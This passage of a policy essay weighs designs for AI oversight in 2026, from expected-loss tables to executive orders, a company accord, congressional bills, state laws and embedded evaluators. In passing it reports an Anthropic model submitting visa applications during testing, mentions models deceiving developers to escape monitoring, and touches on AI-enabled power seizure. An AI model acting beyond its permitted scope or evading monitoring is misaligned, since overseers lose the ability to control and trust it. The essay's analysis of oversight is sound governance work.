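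Having no authority therefore has an expected loss of 5% × 1,000 = 50. The permanent authority has an expected loss of 60, with 10 from catastrophe and 50 from misrule. The authority with a sunset clause has the lowest expected loss of the three at 45, with 20 from catastrophe and 25 from misrule. The table adds two variations.

| Assumptions | No authority | Permanent authority | Authority with sunset clause |
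|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Review works only one time in five | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Chances of catastrophe are 20%, 4% and 8%, and review works half the time | 200 | 90 | 105 |

If review seldom works, having no authority is best. If AI is more dangerous, the permanent authority is best.

In the first row, the permanent authority lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points but raises the risk of misrule by 5, so it does more harm than good. In the last row, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 16 points and still raises the risk of misrule by 5. Compared with permanence, the sunset clause lowers the risk of misrule by 2.5 points in both rows. It raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 point in the first row, so it helps overall, and by 4 points in the last, so it does more harm than good there.

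People may disagree about AI oversight because they disagree about how dangerous AI is without an authority, how much of that danger each design removes, how likely the authority is to govern badly, how often review would correct it, or how bad misrule is compared with catastrophe.

Evidence is most useful for estimating how well review works, because researchers can count how often time limits and changes of government have ended ordinary powers. But no past review faced a ruler with an army of loyal machines. The studies of capture help a little in estimating how likely an authority is to go bad, but they measured lenient bank ratings and doubtful patents, which are very different from permanent misrule.

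People have to rely on models and expert opinion to estimate the danger itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. The interval shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, which could still be far from the truth. The experts also estimated how much "pragmatic mitigations" would help, but they may have had different policies in mind, so their answers are weak evidence about any particular authority.

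### Losses that are hard to compare or separate

No evidence can show that catastrophe and misrule are equally bad. Extinction leaves nobody to suffer or recover, whereas misrule might mean billions of people living badly for a very long time. If the loss from misrule is set at only 100, the losses in the first row become 50, 15 and 22.5, and the permanent authority is best. If it is set at 3,000, they become 50, 160 and 95, and having no authority is best. The choice can therefore depend on what people value, even if they agree about every probability.

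The example also leaves out the harm from delaying useful AI. If that harm were 10 under either authority, the total for the one with a sunset clause would rise from 45 to 55, and having no authority would again be best.

The example also favours having no authority by assuming that this option carries no risk of misrule. Forethought's work on coups suggests that the head of a company or government could use AI to seize power even where no oversight authority exists. If the chance of this is 3 per cent, the expected harm from having no authority rises from 50 to 80, and both authorities look better than none.

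The two dangers are also linked. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes ways AI might lead to everyone's death, observes that this can be prevented only if the power to prevent it exists somewhere, in one place or many. A would-be ruler would want the same power. Legislators may therefore be unable to combine the 1 per cent from one design with a low chance of misrule from another.

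Review may also fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose half of all misrule is clumsy and causes a loss of 200, while the other half is ruthless and causes a loss of 1,800, so the average is still 1,000. If review ends 90 per cent of the clumsy kind but only 10 per cent of the ruthless kind, it still ends half of all misrule, but the expected loss from misrule rises from 25 to 41. The total for the authority with a sunset clause then rises from 45 to 61, the worst of the three. A good average record of review would not reveal this weakness, because most of the record comes from governments that were willing to leave.

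### Whether the numbers help at all

Many people would reject this kind of calculation because the best design depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent or 20, and nobody knows which it is. A table of exact losses can make guesses look like measurements, and someone who has already chosen a design can find figures to support it. Collingridge thought that people facing a new technology usually know too little to calculate expected gains. The OECD chapter says that people also have very little idea how likely some climate outcomes are, but that waiting may still help if it reveals the probabilities.

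The objection is right that a difference in totals, such as 45 against 50, is no reason to choose one authority over another. But we can still use the arithmetic to work out how good something would have to be, which is often easier to judge than how good it is. The sunset clause is best if review works more than 40 per cent of the time with the lower chances of catastrophe, or more than 80 per cent with the higher ones. So even without knowing which chances are right, we can conclude that the sunset clause would be the best choice in both cases if review worked nine times in ten, provided the other assumptions hold.

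Some conclusions don't depend on numerical estimates. Making review more likely to succeed improves a temporary authority whatever the chance of catastrophe, as long as it doesn't weaken the authority in the meantime. Measures that reduce the danger without concentrating power, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, help under all three designs. Pindyck's result also implies that lowering the cost of cancelling a policy makes it easier to justify adopting it early.

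The comparison can also reveal arguments that count only one kind of mistake. People who would accept any authority because extinction is permanent overlook the risk of misrule, while people who would reject every authority because tyranny is permanent overlook both the risk of catastrophe and the tyrants who would not need an authority to gain power. Waiting for better numbers does not avoid the choice, because a legislature that waits has chosen to go without an oversight authority for now. Waiting is reasonable only if the legislature can still create an authority quickly when the evidence arrives.

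## How AI oversight in 2026 stands up to these objections

In early December 2026, the United States still has no federal law that requires anyone to test a frontier model before its release. But federal officials test some models by agreement, three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and private evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Members of Congress have also proposed creating regulators that could block a model.

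Five questions help show how well each arrangement would cope with the dangers critics describe: who appoints and pays the overseer, who controls what it sees, whether it can stop anything, who can overrule it, and what would end it. The Gujarat audits showed why the first matters. If the developer also controls what the overseer sees, even an honest overseer may end up checking paperwork. An overseer that can't stop anything has to rely on somebody else to act on its findings. The answers to the last two questions determine whether the public can correct a bad overseer and whether a company or a president can get rid of a good one.

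In the table, FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR are proposals in Congress. FINRA is the US securities industry's self-regulator, and METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays the overseer | Who controls its information | What it can stop | Who can overrule it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing under the June order | The government | Developers, who choose whether to submit a model | Nothing by itself | The president | A new order, or developers refusing to take part |
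| September accord | Each company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to stop | The company | Companies abandoning it |
| Watchdog that copied FINRA | A mixed board, paid for by members' fees | Members, who must hand over records on request | A member's business | A government regulator and the courts | An act of Congress |
| FRONTIER | The Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Developers, checked by the verifiers | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The president and the courts | Repeal |
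| SAFE AI | The Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside the company | Release, and growth in abilities beyond set limits | The president and the courts | Repeal |
| MONITOR | The Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Developers, checked by the verifiers | Any release without approval | The president and the courts | Repeal |
| State laws | State officials, and in Illinois also an auditor | Developers, who must report serious incidents | Nothing in advance | Courts and legislatures | Repeal or federal preemption |
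| METR at Anthropic | METR employs the staff, and Anthropic lets them in | Anthropic, which can redact reports | Nothing | Nobody can veto a report | Anthropic ending access |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four outside groups, by agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI, which can redact reports | Nothing | OpenAI can only ask for a delay | OpenAI ending the agreements |

### Voluntary tests under unpublished rules

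President Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May 2026, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier version. Politico called the change the AI industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

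Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence before calling this capture. The companies gained from a shorter review, but Trump had his own reason for wanting one and might have shortened it without lobbying. Reducing burdensome regulation was also one of the order's goals, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The officials who test models therefore work under instructions to help the industry as well as check it.

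The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for the tests, including which models should take them. In August, Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House would show the framework only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. Why they should hide which models qualify is less clear. If outsiders don't know the rules, they can't tell when a company skips a test or when officials lower the standard. Patent examiners did favours for future employers in similar conditions, where few people would notice.

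The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government has other powers. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. After the export controls on Anthropic's models, a developer might feel obliged to grant a request for early access.

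People who share Bagley's worries about procedure can see advantages in this arrangement, since officials dealt with the Anthropic models within weeks, far faster than the workplace safety regulator dealt with silica dust. But Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. A president could use the same power to punish a company that supported the other party, and the company would struggle to prove it, especially if the standards were secret. So although the testing programme is weak against a developer that refuses to take part, it gives the government a powerful way to hurt a developer if it wants to.

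### An accord that companies enforce themselves

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to have an internal team make sure the controls work. It also promises to "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

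Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies for "self-policing". Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told them that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that people should rely so much on self-policing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

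In a letter to senators on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others had already asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, holds the evidence and chooses the directors who read the audit. That is close to the system that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The accord does leave room for a better system later, since it suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense.

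A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. By then, an incident had already prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence. Mehta feared that a coordinator might use safety reports for spying, and the temptation would be greater for one who also oversees the intelligence services.

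The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

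A company could meet every December deadline by assigning some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. Goal displacement can begin this way, because officials can count contracts more easily than they can tell whether a model is safer. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the auditor must be in place a month before the standards it will presumably check. This could work well if the auditor helps write demanding standards, but it would then be auditing its own work. Still, the deadlines are an improvement, because from 1 January reporters and legislators will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

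### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The accord relies on a committee of directors to act if the other controls fail. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had more formal power than such a committee normally would. They ran a non-profit that controlled the company, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefited humanity.

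On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave the staff few details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back, and three of those four directors left the board.

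Nobody disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman. The directors lost because they depended on people who had no vote on the board but could ruin the company by leaving. Many employees admired Altman and stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

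A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so it is not a clear example of a board failing to stop a dangerous model. The review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal. Someone who thinks the dismissal was a mistake could say that the employees corrected it. But directors who wanted to halt a profitable model would face the same employees and investors, who would have even more to lose. The directors' formal power would be what Madison called a parchment barrier unless they could explain the danger convincingly or had support from outside the company, for instance from a regulator.

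### A watchdog paid for by its members

One company's employees would find it harder to overturn the decisions of an outside body. Some people have proposed an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that almost every US firm selling securities to the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of its work, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry members on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can review the penalties FINRA imposes.

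Defenders of this model can point out that a private body can pay engineers more than the government does, revise its rules more quickly, and avoid asking Congress for money every year. Its members also have some reason to want strict rules for one another, because a fraud at one firm frightens everyone's customers. AI developers might likewise want strict rules for their rivals, because one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

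Teachout's objection to a special AI regulator would apply to this watchdog too, and more strongly because it would have so few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one without risking much of its budget. The United States has only about five frontier developers. If they shared the watchdog's costs equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget, and losing any one of them would be a serious blow. Making membership and fees compulsory would help, but five companies could still agree on what they wanted much more easily than 3,000 could.

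FINRA's record also includes goal displacement. Allen Stanford ran a fraud worth about $7 billion, based on certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received several warnings about the scheme years before it collapsed. Staff failed to investigate it properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their powers. An AI watchdog with a fixed list of dangers could likewise ignore a new one because it seemed to fall outside the list.

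A private watchdog also faces a legal obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use that kind of power without government supervision. An AI watchdog that had to wait months for a review before blocking a model would be of little use in an emergency, so Congress would probably have to let a government official confirm the watchdog's orders immediately. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss that official, so a private watchdog would give less protection from politics than its structure suggests.

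### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

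The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original bill in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A provisional order would have lapsed after about 45 days. A final order would generally have lasted up to 90 days, though the secretary could have renewed it, according to PolicyRisk.

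The time limits apply the idea of a sunset clause to a single decision. Officials who want to keep a model off the market have to justify the order again every few months, and a mistaken order ends unless somebody renews it. This is a sensible protection against abuse. But if the danger lasts for years, officials have to resist pressure from the developer and the White House at every renewal, and giving way once is enough to release the model. A time limit on an order also differs from a time limit on the regulator itself, which would make Congress vote on whether to keep the regulator.

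The July bill set civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for anyone who ignored an order. A developer earning $20 million a day from a model might still profit by continuing to sell it, if each day counted as one violation. The bill also threatened up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised FRONTIER. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. MONITOR, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

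The choice between requiring a licence and giving the regulator a power to block matters most when the regulator has too few staff. Suppose it can examine four models a year and developers finish ten. If each model needs a licence, six have to wait, whether or not they are dangerous. If models can go on sale unless the regulator objects, those six are sold unexamined. A developer would therefore have a reason to support a larger budget for the regulator under a licensing system, and to oppose one if the regulator only had a power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a requirement to test models before release has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, has the people and tools to keep up.

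FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private "independent verification organisations" for testing. These resemble the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and they might be lenient for the same reason if developers could choose among them. The July version of FRONTIER would have required Congress's auditors, the GAO, to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry, and to recommend ways to keep them so. That would add another guard to Hurwicz's circle, although the GAO could only advise Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five developers to examine.

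SAFE AI, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, takes that approach. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals.

Under SAFE AI, officials could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities, or the resources it puts into developing them. This is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Officials could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The superintelligence ban bill would outlaw systems with certain characteristics from the start, whereas under SAFE AI officials could tighten or loosen the limits as they learned more.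 However, any company that could influence how officials use this discretion would gain a great deal.

Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In the scenario Gan analysed, developing the most dangerous AI at full speed also takes 18 months. If the scenario is roughly right, government evaluators would start work as development was ending. A regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but Congress could avoid some of the delay by giving the evaluators access to the companies before the standards were ready.

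The biggest weakness of the three proposals, which the superintelligence ban bill shares, is that the president could dismiss the cabinet secretary in charge at any time. On the day Trump signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, so a secretary who wanted to block a valuable American model would probably have to persuade him first. A president who feared AI might use the same powers well, but none of these designs protects the regulator from a president who doesn't fear it.

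Congress can't easily solve this by creating an independent commission, because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss most commissioners too. It could instead give some power to people outside the federal government, as SAFE AI would by making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. A president could not stop an injured company from suing, but a lawsuit would come too late if the harm were an unrecoverable catastrophe.

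Preserving state laws would help in a similar way, since state officials could still act if a president weakened the federal regulator. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have let Washington block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Supporters of a single national standard worry about the cost of complying with many different laws. The sponsors of the July version of FRONTIER also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

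None of the proposals is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is the only one with formal support from both parties, because Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced FRONTIER in July, has not joined the revised version. Any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will be in the majority, but Trump could veto them.

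### State laws and the choice of auditor

The states have passed laws that are weaker than the federal proposals, which have not been enacted. California legislators first tried something closer to those proposals with SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models and restricted the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom faced Collingridge's dilemma in deciding whether to sign the bill, and he vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a solution based on better evidence about where AI was heading.

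California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. A developer that complies will probably do so to protect its reputation or its relationship with the state rather than to avoid the fine.

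Defenders can argue that these laws follow Popper's advice. They start with a modest requirement and produce information that legislators can use to decide whether to go further. But officials who learn of an approaching disaster may be unable to do much about it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for lacking a plan and legal powers for responding to an emergency.

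The information also depends on what counts as an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft called the Great American AI Act. The California and New York definitions mostly require actual harm, such as an injury, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The federal draft doesn't require actual harm, but it doesn't cover such deception. The state definitions might therefore miss a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody or deceiving its developer, while the federal one might miss a model that deceived its developer about what it was doing but had not yet caused any trouble.

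Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest AI safety framework in the country. An outside audit could reveal a failure that a developer had not noticed or did not want to report. But if a control fails on a random day of the year, a yearly audit will find it about six months later on average, and the developer may have released several models by then.

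The quality of the audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. Companies usually hire their own, and there are only about five customers, so an auditor that loses one loses about a fifth of the market. That gives it a stronger reason to be lenient than most accountants have. One possible remedy comes from financial auditing. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors. This added rechecks like those that helped in Gujarat, but not random assignment or a common fund, so companies still choose and pay their auditors.

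Illinois could use all three. For now, though, the list of qualified auditors might be so short that the same people would keep meeting, which would weaken both random assignment and rechecks.

Congress could also end the states' experiment with AI oversight by preempting their laws before the first Illinois audit takes place. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on a national policy for AI, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these as part of an effort to remove obstacles to winning the AI race with China. The states continued to pass AI laws despite these moves.

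### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have closer access to frontier developers than state officials do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

METR soon published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet, which an overseer fully controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to do. In early November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

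But METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable safety concern but also a commercial reason to hide it from competitors. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more, and they have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it. METR's freedom to disclose how much was missing is one of the most valuable parts of the arrangement, because the report would otherwise have looked better supported than it was.

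Five days after METR's estimate, Anthropic said it had met the threshold that its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR may have influenced the decision, but it could not have forced Anthropic to make it.

A bank examiner works for the government, sees documents without the bank's permission, and can give the bank a rating that has legal consequences. None of this is true of METR's staff, but METR can publish most of what it concludes, whereas the public rarely sees a bank examiner's report. An arrangement that combined the strengths of both would let evaluators show the redacted evidence to a regulator, or to a second evaluator that could say whether the evidence supported the published conclusions.

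Evaluators who work inside a company every day are also exposed to Kwak's cultural capture. US bank regulators periodically move their lead examiners to other banks to reduce this risk. METR could rotate its six people too, but each new person would need time to learn how the company works.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors, like having several enforcers, makes a bad result harder to hide only if more than one of them can see it. If one assessor studies a model's internal workings and another tests its behaviour, each may be the only outsider who knows about the problems it finds.

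An assessor can refuse OpenAI's request for a delay. But OpenAI will decide whether to renew the agreement, so an assessor that wants to return next year has a reason to cooperate. METR is in a slightly stronger position because it works at both companies and can compare them. It would still lose a great deal if either company ended its access.

Defenders can reasonably say that within weeks these arrangements produced information that no law required anyone to disclose. Legislators could keep that advantage and remove the main weakness by making access compulsory, as SAFE AI would for government evaluators. Private evaluators could then publish criticism without worrying that the company would cut off their access.

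### Why a company might ask for regulation

Critics who expect capture are suspicious when AI companies support regulation, and the companies have given them some reason by asking for an antitrust exemption and federal preemption. But a company can also want a rule because it would be at a competitive disadvantage if it behaved well alone.

Suppose five developers could each prevent a disaster at their own company by spending $1 billion a year on safeguards. If none of them does, each expects to lose $2 billion a year, because a disaster at any of the five would turn the public against all of them. A developer that acts alone pays $1 billion, loses another $3 billion in sales to cheaper rivals, and removes only a fifth of the danger, which saves it $0.4 billion, so it ends up $3.6 billion worse off. If a law makes all five pay, each spends $1 billion to avoid a $2 billion loss. A developer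 could therefore lobby for the law purely out of self-interest, and the public would benefit too.

The details of a rule are better evidence of capture than a company's support for it. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Great American AI Act would not count a developer with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. Stigler expected industries to seek barriers against newcomers, but these thresholds mostly put the burden on established companies. They also leave a gap, because a small company with rich investors could train a dangerous model before it had any revenue.

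A company can sincerely want one rule and try to profit from another. The shorter federal review helps every developer in a hurry, and an antitrust exemption could help the largest ones keep prices high. Legislators can decide on each request without working out what executives really want. For example, they can accept a developer's support for mandatory audits and still refuse to let it choose the auditor.
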